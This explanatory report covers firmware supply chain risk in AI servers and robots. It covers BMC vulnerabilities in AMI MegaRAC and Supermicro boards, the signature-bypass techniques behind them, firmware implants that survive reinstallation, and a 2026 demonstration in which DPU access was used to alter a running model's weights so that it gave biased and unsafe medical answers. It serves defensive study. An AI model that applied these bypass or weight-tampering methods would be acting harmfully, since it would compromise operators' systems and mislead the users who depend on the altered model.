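# Supply chain risk in AI hardware and firmware: hidden dependencies, attestation and joint red-teaming

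## Components, firmware and suppliers in AI servers and robots

Supply chain risk in AI hardware is the chance that a server or robot is unsafe because of something a supplier did or failed to prevent. Much of that risk lies in firmware, the software inside a hardware component that starts and controls it, usually where the operating system can't inspect it. Network cards, disk drives, power supplies and the motors in a robot's knees all have firmware. Many different companies write it, and the buyer normally gets a finished file to install, without the source code.

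Firmware starts before the operating system and often has wider access to the machine. Someone who controls the firmware may therefore be able to bypass protections that the operating system and the AI software running on it rely on.

### An AI server: the NVIDIA DGX B300

The chip designer NVIDIA sells the DGX B300, a server for training and running AI models. According to NVIDIA, it contains eight GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic), two Intel Xeon processors, two switch chips that let the GPUs exchange data, ten NVIDIA network cards, ten solid-state drives and, in the alternating-current version, twelve power supplies.

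The B300 also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's main board (in the B300, on a replaceable module) that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is off. An administrator can use the BMC's web page to cut the power, use the server's screen and keyboard from another building, and install new firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. The BMC depends very little on the rest of the machine, and still runs when the B300 has fewer than three working power supplies and does not boot.

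The table groups the components listed in NVIDIA's August 2026 release notes for the server's firmware, *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, and adds what each kind of firmware generally does.

| Component | What its firmware does | Maker of the part, where the notes name one |
|---|---|---|
| SBIOS (start-up code for the main board) | Starts the processors and memory, then loads the operating system | None |
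| BMC | Remote control, sensors, fans, updates | None |
| GPUs | Starts each GPU and sets its power and clock speeds | NVIDIA's own product |
| GPU tray controller (HMC) | Monitors and updates the tray that holds the GPUs | None |
| NVSwitch chips | Route data between GPUs | NVIDIA's own product |
| Network cards | Move data between servers and to storage | NVIDIA; Intel for one slower port |
| PCIe switches | Connect processors, cards and drives inside the server | Broadcom |
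| Programmable logic chips (CPLDs and an FPGA) | Switch components on in the right order, pass signals between them | None |
| Drives | Decide where data physically goes, handle errors and encryption | Micron; SK hynix |
| Power supplies | Regulate voltage, report faults | Delta |
| Security chips (ERoT and TPM) | Check other firmware, store keys and measurements | None |

The last column gives the maker of the part, which is not always the company that wrote its firmware. Drive makers usually write their own, but BMC firmware and the SBIOS are often written by a specialist company that the buyer has never dealt with.

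The August notes have 21 lines but 24 version numbers, because NVIDIA versions the two Broadcom switches separately and gives three numbers for the power supply. Twenty-four is the closest figure to an official count of separate firmware images in this server. The server holds many more copies, since each GPU, network card and power supply carries its own. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* includes a sample printout from one B300 with 70 entries. The printout omits the ten drives, the TPM and the Intel network chip, which are in the release notes and would bring the total to 82. It also includes some controllers that the release notes omit, such as a management chip for the links between GPUs. Both lists come from the manufacturer, and neither is complete.

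A single line can also cover several programs. Paul Asadoorian of Eclypsium, which sells firmware-checking tools, pointed out in the company's *Securing the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2025) that one GPU runs several kinds of firmware for its different subsystems. Even two servers of the same model can differ. NVIDIA's *Version 25.11.2*, an earlier B300 release, covers power supplies from both Delta and LiteON, each with its own firmware.

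An operator who assembled a full list would have to keep revising it. NVIDIA changed six of the 24 version numbers, five of them on the GPU tray, between the July release (*DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*) and the August one. By early December it had also listed newer versions for the BMC and the SBIOS. Installing everything on the motherboard tray one item at a time takes about an hour and 49 minutes. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, updates to the programmable logic and the ERoT chips take effect only after the operator cuts all power to the machine. An operator with thousands of servers running paid work therefore has a reason to delay these updates.

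Data centres also contain firmware outside the servers. In NVIDIA's larger rack systems, the switches that connect GPUs across the rack sit in their own trays, and NVIDIA supplies separate BMC, BIOS, FPGA, CPLD and ERoT firmware for these trays.

### A humanoid robot: the Unitree G1

The G1 is a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall from Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China. Robot makers seldom publish anything like NVIDIA's version table, so an inventory of the G1 is rougher and has to rely on product specifications and the work of people who have opened the machine.

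The main computer uses a processor from the Chinese chip designer Rockchip. It runs Linux and Unitree's own software for balance and walking, and its start-up code comes at least partly from Rockchip. Versions for researchers add a second computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module, for running AI models. NVIDIA supplies the module's boot firmware and a version of Linux. The robot has between 23 and 43 motorised joints, depending on the version. A small controller at each joint turns commands such as "hold this angle" into electric current, thousands of times a second. Unitree designs its own motors and presumably writes the controllers' firmware too.

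The robot's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios need firmware that radio chip makers almost always supply as a compiled file, even to the company that builds the robot. The Livox laser scanner, the RealSense depth camera and the battery also have their own firmware.

The last item is the cloud service, which connects the robot to Unitree's phone app and delivers updates. It belongs in the inventory even though it runs on someone else's servers and so is not firmware. Unitree can change it at any time without the owner installing anything, and inspecting every chip in the robot would reveal nothing about it.

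A server's firmware mostly handles data. In the robot, a fault in one joint controller can move a limb.

### How one image reaches the operator

A BMC image usually passes through five companies. The first, most often ASPEED of Taiwan, designs the controller chip and supplies low-level code for driving its circuits. A firmware house then builds a complete product on that code. The best known is AMI, based in Georgia, US, which sells a BMC package called MegaRAC and start-up firmware called Aptio. AMI (2025) announced that both had passed NVIDIA's test suites for the GB200 and GB300 NVL72, racks with 72 GPUs each, and that makers of such systems could therefore use AMI's firmware when getting their own products certified.

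The board maker then adapts the package to a particular board, specifying details such as which sensor is on which wire and how fast the fans should turn at a given temperature. The server brand adds its own features and version number, tests the result and publishes it for customers. Sometimes the board maker and the server brand are the same company. Finally, the operator downloads and installs the file. Lenovo, for example, gives its customers step-by-step instructions for updating the BMC, start-up firmware, GPU tray controller and network chips in its GPU servers.

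By the time firmware reaches a customer, its label often no longer lists the earlier suppliers. For example, a Cisco guide to one of its GPU servers lists "Cisco BMC firmware" with a Cisco version number. The label is accurate in that Cisco supplies and supports the image, but a customer cannot tell from it whose code is inside.

The B300 has the same problem, because NVIDIA's notes do not name the author of its BMC firmware. Earlier DGX servers ran AMI's BMC firmware, according to a SecurityWeek article on flaws that affected them and other vendors' products. The B300's BMC image includes Redis, an open-source database that NVIDIA's security researchers also found in an AMI package they took apart. But Redis is extremely common, so this is at best suggestive evidence that the B300 runs AMI's firmware too.

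Open-source programs such as Redis are also part of the supply chain, because firmware companies include them in what they ship. Each program has its own developers and its own flaws. The GPU tray package that NVIDIA was distributing in July 2026 fixed three flaws whose catalogue numbers date from 2019 and 2021, years before the B300 existed.

### Opaque dependencies

An opaque dependency is a component or service that a product relies on but that the product's buyer cannot name, read or observe in operation. A buyer can be able to do one of these and not the others.

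A buyer can identify the B300's Micron drives down to the part number, but can't tell from the release notes who supplied its BMC firmware. Knowing the supplier is useful mainly when something goes wrong. If AMI announces a flaw, an operator who does not know that a server contains AMI's code has no reason to act.

Buyers can almost never read the source code of a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware. Even NVIDIA, a far more powerful customer than most, had no source code when its offensive security team examined the AMI package. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the team worked backwards from the finished image, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. This took specialists, and few hospitals or universities that buy a GPU server have them. Some BMC firmware is easier to read because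 its maker builds on OpenBMC, an open-source project, but Asadoorian cautions that one proprietary component can tie the whole image to an old version of Linux.

Published source code does not show a buyer what firmware a machine is running, since the installed copy may differ from the published one. Wes Dobry, also of Eclypsium, complained in the same podcast that administrators can write a new image to most BMCs but cannot read the installed one back to check it. He also said that no BMC on the market offered a way to verify its firmware. Dobry's employer sells a remedy, and the statement looks too broad for the B300, which has a separate ERoT chip next to the BMC for checking its firmware. (ERoT stands for embedded root of trust; a root of trust is the component whose correct behaviour all later security checks assume.) His complaint is more persuasive for older and cheaper servers, which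 are very common. GPU firmware is easier to check, as Dobry said, because NVIDIA provides tools for identifying which firmware its GPUs are running.

The robot's cloud service does worst on these tests. The owner knows which company runs it and very little else.

### Three causes of exposure

Bad firmware can reach a machine through an honest mistake, tampering in transit, or a deliberate act by the supplier. A check that works well against one of these may be worthless against another.

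Security flaws are usually honest mistakes. The 18 in AMI's package appear to be, and they involve careless handling of passwords and memory and a lack of protections that desktop software has had for years. AMI patched them after NVIDIA reported them.

Tampering on the way means someone other than the supplier alters the product before or after it reaches the operator. Dobry's examples are interception at resellers and at the integrators who assemble systems for customers. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, describes counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. The risk continues after delivery, because an earlier customer of a rented server may have had full access to its hardware. Owners sometimes install altered firmware themselves. Dobry found that he needed a version of NVIDIA's firmware modified by a stranger to unlock every function of a GPU he had bought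 for home use, and he said this left him with questions about anything he might run on that GPU afterwards.

Deliberate insertion by the supplier is the hardest to deal with. The supplier has the source code, the keys and a legitimate reason to send updates. It can also disguise a back door as a bug, so that even someone who finds the flaw may be unable to show it was intentional. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware that would let AI developers prove to outsiders, including rival states, how they use their chips. The design goals include the absence of back doors and intentional security flaws, and a way for third parties to verify the system. Deliberate insertion may be a remote worry for a company buying servers from a supplier it has used for a decade, but it may well be the main one between governments.

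### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a fixed procedure computes from a file. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 256 bits regardless of the file's size. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Finding a second file that matches a given hash by brute force would take on the order of 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, which is infeasible, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A measurement is a hash of code or configuration that a device computes and records before the code runs. Dobry wanted BMC makers to provide a measurement of the installed firmware so that he could compare it and track changes. But a hash is useful only when compared with a reference value, the measurement expected from approved firmware, and an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace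 the hash listed beside it.

A digital signature deals with that problem. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. To sign a firmware image, the maker computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits this exact file, and nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key. Petrie and Aarne describe the two main uses in hardware. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. A device with rollback protection also refuses versions older than the version number stored in its secure memory, which stops an attacker from reinstalling a signed but flawed release. Signatures protect well against tampering in transit. They don't protect against a maker's honest mistakes or a supplier's deliberate back door, because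 these are signed along with the rest of the firmware.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain company or device. The signer may have a certificate from someone else, and the chain continues up to a root key that the person checking has already decided to trust. The web page of the B300's BMC, for example, needs a certificate so that an administrator's browser can tell it is talking to the right machine. The administrator can either upload one from a recognised authority or have the BMC generate its own, valid for up to ten years. A self-made certificate shows only that the machine holds the matching private key, and anyone can make one with any name on it. Firmware releases also need certificates and keys. NVIDIA lists a certificate, a public key and files of reference values with the signed packages for its GB300 rack system.

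### Two meanings of "attestation"

Engineers and lawyers use "attestation" to mean different things. In engineering, it is a device's signed report of its identity and measurements. For example, a GPU might use a key that its manufacturer placed in the chip to sign a report identifying the unit and giving the hash of its firmware. A separate party or service, called the verifier, compares the report with reference values and a policy.

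In law and procurement, "attestation" often means a company's signed statement about its product or practices. For example, an officer of a software company signs the US government's Secure Software Development Attestation Form to declare that the company follows certain practices. Here, "supplier declaration" means such a statement, and "attestation" always means the device's report. AMI's announcement about NVIDIA's test suites is closer to a supplier declaration, although a press release carries less legal weight than a signed form.

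A device's report and a company's signed declaration cover different things. A chip can measure the code it is about to run, but not whether the programmers reviewed one another's work or whether the company screens its staff. A declaration can cover those practices, but the officer who signs it in January cannot know what a particular server will be running in June. A declaration is also easier to falsify, because it takes only a signature and the deterrent is the risk of being caught, whereas forging a device's report requires stealing a key or defeating the hardware.

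## How server firmware flaws spread between vendors and survive updates

On 11 March 2025 AMI released a fix for a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that it licenses to server makers. The flaw let anyone who could reach a server's BMC over a network become its administrator without a password. Several brands had built products on the same code, so their products had the same flaw, and customers had to wait for each brand to release its own version of the fix. By late June attackers were using the flaw.

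Operators install such fixes through the BMC's update function, which is supposed to reject firmware the maker has not signed. On many boards from Supermicro, an American server maker, an attacker could get altered firmware past that check. Supermicro needed a year and three rounds of patches to fix the flaw.

### CVE-2024-54085: one flaw in many brands

The AMI flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-54085, was in MegaRAC's version of Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. Redfish normally requires a password, but a BMC may accept requests without one if they come from the server's own operating system over an internal link. MegaRAC therefore had to determine where each request came from.

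It did so by reading an address in the request's header, the lines of information that come before the content. The sender writes the header and can put any address in it. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that MegaRAC's web server added its own value after whatever the sender had written, but the program that decided whether to ask for a password read only the first part. An outsider could therefore pass for the server's own operating system.

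Eclypsium found the flaw while studying AMI's fix for a similar one from 2023. That fix had worked, but Eclypsium could not tell whether the fix had missed a related case or AMI had introduced the new flaw through another change. In Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #54*, recorded in July 2025, Vlad Babkin, who found the flaw, called it one of the easiest bugs to exploit.

Eclypsium used the flaw to create an administrator account on HPE's Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing. This gives an attacker all the BMC's remote controls, including the ability to turn off Secure Boot so that the server will start an altered operating system. Eclypsium also warned that an attacker could restart a server endlessly or damage it with excessive voltage. In an earlier demonstration using AMI's 2023 flaws, Babkin made a server shut down every ten seconds, too soon for anyone to start it normally.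 The 2025 flaw does not by itself let an attacker run programs on the BMC, but other MegaRAC flaws, including some that NVIDIA found, let anyone who has logged in do so.

Besides the XD670, Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in an Asus server and found it in ASRock Rack firmware by analysing the code without running it. Lenovo, Gigabyte and the storage company NetApp published notices about their own products. A server's brand is a poor guide to whether it is affected. According to Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), HPE uses MegaRAC in its Cray and Apollo lines but its own firmware in its mainstream ProLiant servers. Dell also uses its own firmware and said its servers were unaffected, although Wes Dobry said on the Eclypsium podcast that some Dell power switches run MegaRAC. Network World also lists NVIDIA, Supermicro, Fujitsu and Huawei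 as MegaRAC users, but that does not establish that any of their products had this flaw.

Manufacturers can need time to find out what is in their own products. NetApp (2025) published its first notice on 28 March. A week later it added the BMCs of eight storage models to the affected list, but noted that four of them ran versions without the flaw. On 9 April it was still investigating five others.

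### Separate patches and separate delays

Before operators could install AMI's fix, each manufacturer had to merge it into its own adapted copy of MegaRAC, test the result and publish it, often more than once. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) lists four fixed versions. The version a customer needs depends on the BMC chip, whether the board has an Arm processor, and the type of video connector.

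The table shows how long some of this took. The dates for HPE, Lenovo and Asus come from Network World, and the dates for Gigabyte and NetApp come from the companies' notices.

| Company | What it had released, in 2025 | Days after AMI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| HPE | Patch for the Cray XD670, 20 March | 9 |
| Lenovo | Patch, 17 April | 37 |
| Asus | Patches for four boards, in the week of 24 April | About 44 |
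| Gigabyte | Notice listing the fixed versions, 25 April | 45 |
| NetApp | No patch by 9 April | More than 29 |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The Asus files are dated March, but Network World could not confirm when Asus posted them. Eclypsium's March article links to a Lenovo notice, so Lenovo may have published something earlier, unless Eclypsium added the link afterwards. NetApp had no patch and advised customers to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict who could reach it.

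Once a patch exists, operators still have to take servers out of service to install it. Babkin had never seen a BMC that updates itself, and he said many people are afraid to update BMCs because it can go wrong. Even a new server could have the flaw if it left the factory before March 2025 and arrived months later.

Some old servers will never get a patch. *Broken Trust* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common this is for start-up firmware. Matrosov and Pagani's employer, Binarly, tracks about 10,000 fairly recent models of PCs, servers and other devices, and manufacturers had released no new firmware for a quarter of them in the previous two years. Binarly, like Eclypsium, sells firmware-checking tools.

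Checking whether a machine already has the fix is also difficult. AMI fixed the flaw in MegaRAC versions 12.7 and 13.5, but manufacturers choose their own version numbers. The XD670 versions that Eclypsium tested were 1.09, 1.13 and 1.17. Gigabyte's numbers look like AMI's, which may be worse because they can mislead. For example, a Gigabyte version numbered 12.61.20 would contain the fix on an Arm board but not on another board with the same BMC chip and a VGA port. Babkin thought the only precise test was to try the exploit. Eclypsium published scripts for doing this in July, reasoning that attackers already had the means to do it.

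### Exposed machines and known attacks

Eclypsium searched the public internet for affected machines in March 2025 and found roughly 1,000. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) reported 4,110 devices that appeared to run MegaRAC, judging by certificates that AMI seemed to have issued. Neither company could see the devices' firmware versions, so neither figure is a count of vulnerable machines. Paul Asadoorian, the podcast's host, noticed that the search service had labelled some of his results as honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

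Most BMCs are on private management networks, where internet scans can't find them. Eclypsium estimated in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of servers used MegaRAC. Dobry worried about an attacker who has already taken over an administrator's computer. If that computer can reach one BMC, it can probably reach all of them, and using the flaw on a thousand servers takes about as much effort as using it on one.

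CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, citing evidence that attackers were using it. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to apply the manufacturers' mitigations or stop using the product. CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, and Eclypsium had no evidence linking the attacks to a particular group. It is therefore unclear what the attackers did after gaining access.

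Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue, although researchers had been reporting serious ones for years. Babkin suggested that attackers may have had trouble reaching BMCs, because careful operators keep them on separate networks, or that earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. Unnoticed attacks are hard to rule out because operators generally cannot run security software on a BMC, and the attackers may have known the code better than the operators did. In 2023 Eclypsium reported that AMI's source code had leaked online and that the leak had helped its own research.

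### How a BMC checks a signed update

In *Broken Trust* (2025), Anton Ivanov, another Binarly researcher, analyzes the update check on several Supermicro boards and describes its three main steps.

The BMC first takes a public key from the firmware it is already running, and a signature from the uploaded file. It then reads a table, also in the uploaded file, that gives the position and size of each part of the new firmware. The parts include the bootloader (the first program the BMC runs), the kernel (the core of its operating system) and the file system. The BMC cuts out the parts that count as signed, joins them end to end and computes one hash:

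d = SHA-512(R<sub>1</sub> ‖ R<sub>2</sub> ‖ … ‖ R<sub>n</sub>)

Here R<sub>1</sub> is the part of the file that the first signed entry in the table points to, R<sub>2</sub> is the part that the second points to, and so on. The symbol ‖ means concatenation. Finally, the BMC uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for d, and installs the file if it is.

A valid signature shows that these parts, joined in this order, are the bytes Supermicro signed. But d depends only on the contents of the parts, not on their positions in the file. After the update, the BMC runs whatever is where it expects the bootloader, kernel and file system. An attacker who can change the table can make the check read Supermicro's genuine code from a spare area of the file, while putting their own code where the BMC will run it.

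The table was itself among the signed parts, which should have protected it from this, but the BMC did not check that the copy it hashed was the copy it had followed. Because the check relied on the file's own description of its layout, a file could contain a genuine table for the BMC to hash and an altered one for it to follow.

### Supermicro's three rounds of patches

NVIDIA's offensive security team found the first version of this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a patch in January 2025. The same round of patches fixed two related flaws in the code meant to reject bad files. That code copied data from an uploaded file into memory without checking that the data would fit, so an attacker could take over the BMC. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) found hundreds of Supermicro products affected by the three flaws. To exploit any of them, an attacker first needs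 administrator access to the BMC or to the server's operating system.

Supermicro's patch for CVE-2024-10237 limited the positions that the firmware file's table could list and specified which parts had to be marked as signed. It did not require the table itself to be at a set position. The BMC still searched the file for the table's label and used the first match, so an attacker could place a forged table ahead of the real one. Binarly found that a forged table with a single oversized entry could satisfy both new rules, and this flaw became CVE-2025-7937.

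Binarly found a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, on the X13SEM-F, a board that Supermicro's documentation says has a root of trust for BMC firmware. The board runs its update check in a small protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system, which makes the check harder to tamper with. But the check still used a table from the uploaded file. Ivanov altered 512 bytes of the kernel, uploaded the file to a real board and confirmed that the BMC installed and ran it. The root of trust did not catch the change when the BMC restarted, because the board verifies only the bootloader at start-up.

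Supermicro also used a safer method on the X12STL-F, where the positions of the signed parts are written into the checking code, so an uploaded file cannot change them. Binarly could still run untrusted firmware on that board by writing it directly to the memory chip. The BMC's processor supports a root of trust that should have stopped this, but it was not active on this product. A customer comparing these boards by their specifications would probably have misjudged which had the better update check.

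Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of September 2025 acknowledges both of Binarly's findings and lists fixed firmware versions for almost 100 products affected by CVE-2025-6198 and about 30 affected by CVE-2025-7937. The products affected by CVE-2025-6198 include the H13DSG-OM, which Supermicro uses in a system built around AMD's MI300X AI chips. Supermicro said it was not aware of any malicious use of either flaw.

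The September patches also failed. Matrosov and Pagani report that the patch for CVE-2025-7937 added a rule about the table's position but removed the January rules, which allowed an earlier style of attack again. Binarly told Supermicro on 16 October that it had bypassed both September fixes, and Supermicro confirmed the problem eight days later. The new flaws are tracked as CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), one of them could let an attacker make any change to the bootloader and the file would still pass the check.

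Supermicro released patches for both in January 2026. On boards like the X12STW-F, the table must now have a fixed position and size and be marked as signed, and the other parts must be at approved positions. The installed firmware now supplies most of the information the BMC used to take from the file.

Matrosov and Pagani consider these flaws fixed but point out a weakness in the patch for the X13SEM-F. Supermicro put the new checks in an ordinary software library outside the protected environment, where an attacker who already has full control of the BMC's operating system could bypass them. Flaws that let attackers run commands on a BMC do occur. For example, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of June 2026 credits the red team of CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, with finding that an attacker with administrator privileges could make the BMCs of some boards run unintended commands.

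CISA recorded no known exploitation of CVE-2025-12007 as of 17 January 2026, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability catalogue. The evidence for the whole Supermicro series consists of demonstrations, which are convincing because Ivanov ran altered firmware on a real board and Binarly published files that others can test.

Binarly advises administrators to compare the hash of a downloaded update with the one on the manufacturer's website before installing it. This protects against a bad download, but it would not have stopped these attacks, in which someone with administrator access uploads their own file.

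### Old versions with valid signatures

Old firmware keeps its valid signature even after the manufacturer releases a version that fixes its flaws, so a BMC also needs rollback protection. In September 2025 the X13SEM-F had no effective rollback protection, and Ivanov could replace version 01.04.15 with the older 01.02.33. Binarly could still install an older version over the latest one when it reported its October findings.

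Besides storing a minimum version number, a manufacturer can change its signing key and stop accepting the old one, which makes every earlier release unusable. Supermicro did not change its keys in January 2026, according to Matrosov and Pagani. Other changes in the new firmware currently prevent downgrades, but they warn that downgrades may become possible again. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for the January patches says that some boards may need an intermediate "transition" version first, and that customers should use it only for upgrading.

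The same problem exists in the start-up code for a computer's main processor. Binarly found a flaw, CVE-2025-3052, in a program that carried a valid signature under a Microsoft certificate. Many computers accept that certificate, and an attacker could use the program to bypass Secure Boot on any of them. Microsoft added 14 hashes to the list of programs that Secure Boot must refuse, but a computer that has not received the new list still accepts those programs. Malware called HybridPetya uses another signed but flawed program to bypass Secure Boot on out-of-date systems. The security company ESET found it on a site for sharing malware samples, which does not show that it had victims.

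### PKfail and the trouble with shared keys

Secure Boot depends on a Platform Key. An attacker who has the private half of that key can change the list of signers that a computer accepts, and so get malicious code past even a flawless signature check. Each manufacturer is supposed to generate its own Platform Key and keep the private half secret.

AMI supplied its customers with sample Platform Keys for reference, and some manufacturers left them in finished products, a problem Binarly named PKfail. Supermicro confirmed in July 2024 that some of its products had used AMI's sample keys and said it had fixed the problem. Matrosov and Pagani say that one private key was publicly available on GitHub for six months.

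An attacker with that key and control of the operating system could have approved their own start-up programs on any computer that used it. Secure Boot would have been on and every signature valid, even though anyone who had found the key on GitHub could have made those signatures. Sharing a key also spreads the damage between brands, much as sharing code does. Supermicro's announcement describes what attackers might do with PKfail but mentions no real attacks.

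Binarly also found test keys on the X13SEM-F, where the BMC used them to check parts of its own firmware at start-up. Supermicro replied that additional checks with its production keys made this harmless. After demonstrating CVE-2025-6198, Alex Matrosov told The Hacker News (2025) that Supermicro's statement was "not accurate". His evidence undermines Supermicro's reassurance, because an altered kernel passed the update check and ran. It does not show that anyone outside Supermicro had the private halves of the test keys. Another check may have existed but covered less than Supermicro claimed.

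### Why reinstalling the operating system does not remove an implant

An implant is malicious code that an attacker leaves in a machine to keep access to it. People who suspect an intrusion often erase the server's drives and reinstall the operating system. Neither this nor replacing the drives removes an implant in the BMC's firmware, because the BMC keeps its firmware on a separate memory chip on the main board. The implant starts again as soon as the BMC has power, and it can then use the BMC's normal functions to interfere with the new operating system.

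Reinstalling the BMC's firmware may not remove an implant, because the BMC usually carries out its own updates. Babkin said that if he were the attacker, he would have the implant report a successful update and leave itself in place. An implant could also interfere with the signature check, since on the Supermicro boards both the checking code and the public key are part of the installed firmware.

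A root of trust outside the BMC's firmware can help if it checks all of that firmware every time the BMC starts. On the X13SEM-F as Ivanov tested it, an altered kernel would have survived every restart.

Babkin thought the only way to be sure was to open the server, connect a programming device to the memory chip and write clean firmware directly. Even then he would have wanted to do the same for every other chip whose memory could hold malicious code. The procedure is slow and can destroy the chip if the technician attaches the device backwards. The operator may also have to clean many machines at once, because an implant on one BMC could spread to others over the management network and reinfect a server that was just cleaned.

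An implant can also outlast a change of owner or tenant. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated this on bare-metal cloud servers, which a provider rents whole to one customer after another. Malicious BMC firmware that one customer installed could remain when the next took over the machine. The same could happen with a second-hand server, whose buyer is even less likely to know who controlled it before.

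## How control of firmware becomes control of a model

An attacker who controls a server's firmware can spy on the server or switch it off. If the server runs an AI model, the attacker may also be able to change the model's answers without altering its files. Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated this in October 2026, starting from a component that already had access to the server's memory. Researchers at the University of Toronto reached GPU memory with attacks that require only permission to run a program on the GPU, without compromised firmware or a malicious supplier.

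### From the signed file to the answer

A trained model is mostly a list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it answers a question. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The developer can sign the files, and the operator can check the signature much as a BMC checks a firmware update. After this check, the weights pass through several more places before they affect an answer.

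| Where the model is | What happens there | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Drive or network storage | The weights wait as files, sometimes encrypted | A signature or hash, if the operator uses one |
| The server's main memory | The processor reads the files and prepares the weights for the GPUs | The same signature or hash, normally once, during loading |
| GPU memory | The weights stay for as long as the model runs, often for days | Error correction, which is meant for accidents |
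| The GPU's arithmetic circuits | The GPU reads weights again for each word or part of a word it produces | Usually nothing |
| Output | The answer goes to the user | Sometimes a filter for harmful content, which does not look at the weights |

The signature therefore covers the file, but the answers come from a copy that nobody has checked since loading. *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this, an "integrity gap". The gap also affects system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model) and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the report's list of what controls a running model, which includes firmware, memory controllers and management processors.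 Any of these with enough privilege could change the model after the check.

The check is harder to repeat while the model runs. Loading software often converts the weights to another format or splits them between GPUs, so a hash of the weights in memory no longer matches the file's hash. The checking program also runs on the machine it checks, so an attacker who can write to memory might alter the program or restore the original weights until the check is over. Attestation may not help, because a device's report usually covers only what it measured at start-up.

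Encryption protects a model only until the GPU has to compute with it. NVIDIA describes a design in which a server must attest to its hardware before it receives the keys to a model. The server then loads the signed, encrypted files directly into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine and its operator. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, on the website of the AI company Anthropic, points out that the GPU's calculations need direct access to the unencrypted values. Security then depends on preventing unauthorized access to the memory that holds them.

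### The demonstration of 29 October 2026

Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the demonstration as a joint project with NVIDIA. CNN reported on it the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the research, gives two conditions for the demonstrated attack. The attacker must already have access to the server's BMC or its data processing unit (DPU), and the security settings that would interfere with the attack must be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor and operating system that handles networking and security work for the server's main processors. Like many cards, it can read and write the server's main memory without going through those processors. This makes the card fast, but it also lets an attacker who controls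 the card change code and data anywhere in memory that the card can reach.

Eclypsium used this kind of access on an NVIDIA platform to alter a model's weights remotely. The altered model gave a considerably higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. It also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. That time presumably excludes breaking into the DPU and working out which weights to change.

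Neither Kalaycı nor 何 says how often the altered model gave the bad answers, or whether it still answered other questions well. Both factors would affect how long an attacker could go unnoticed.

Eclypsium's report also describes what an attacker might do to a model that writes software. According to Geller, a small change could bias such a model toward unsafe components or make it weaken the code that checks certificates. The flaws would then end up in other people's products. This is a prediction, not one of the two results.

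Eclypsium says traditional security tools can't see such an attack. This is plausible because these tools mostly monitor files, programs and network connections. A DPU that writes to memory changes no file and starts no program on the server, so the model's file on the drive still matches its hash. Users may not notice either, because the answers are still fluent and a chatbot's answers vary somewhat each time. Reloading the model from the drive would restore the weights, but a DPU still under the attacker's control could change them again.

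NVIDIA's DOCA Argus tool looks for threats by analysing memory while AI software runs. According to NVIDIA, it runs on BlueField, the company's line of DPUs. The DPU is a good place to watch for an attacker in the server's operating system, because that attacker cannot easily switch the tool off. If the attacker controls the DPU, however, the operator is relying on a monitor that runs on the compromised component.

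### How much the starting access concedes

An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block this route, 何 reports. The spokesperson was probably referring to the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory each card can reach. NVIDIA also offers confidential computing, which runs the model inside a TEE. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that this should prevent people with privileged access to the host or the network from seeing the weights by normal means. It excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through signals such as timing) and flaws in the software that runs the model inside the TEE.

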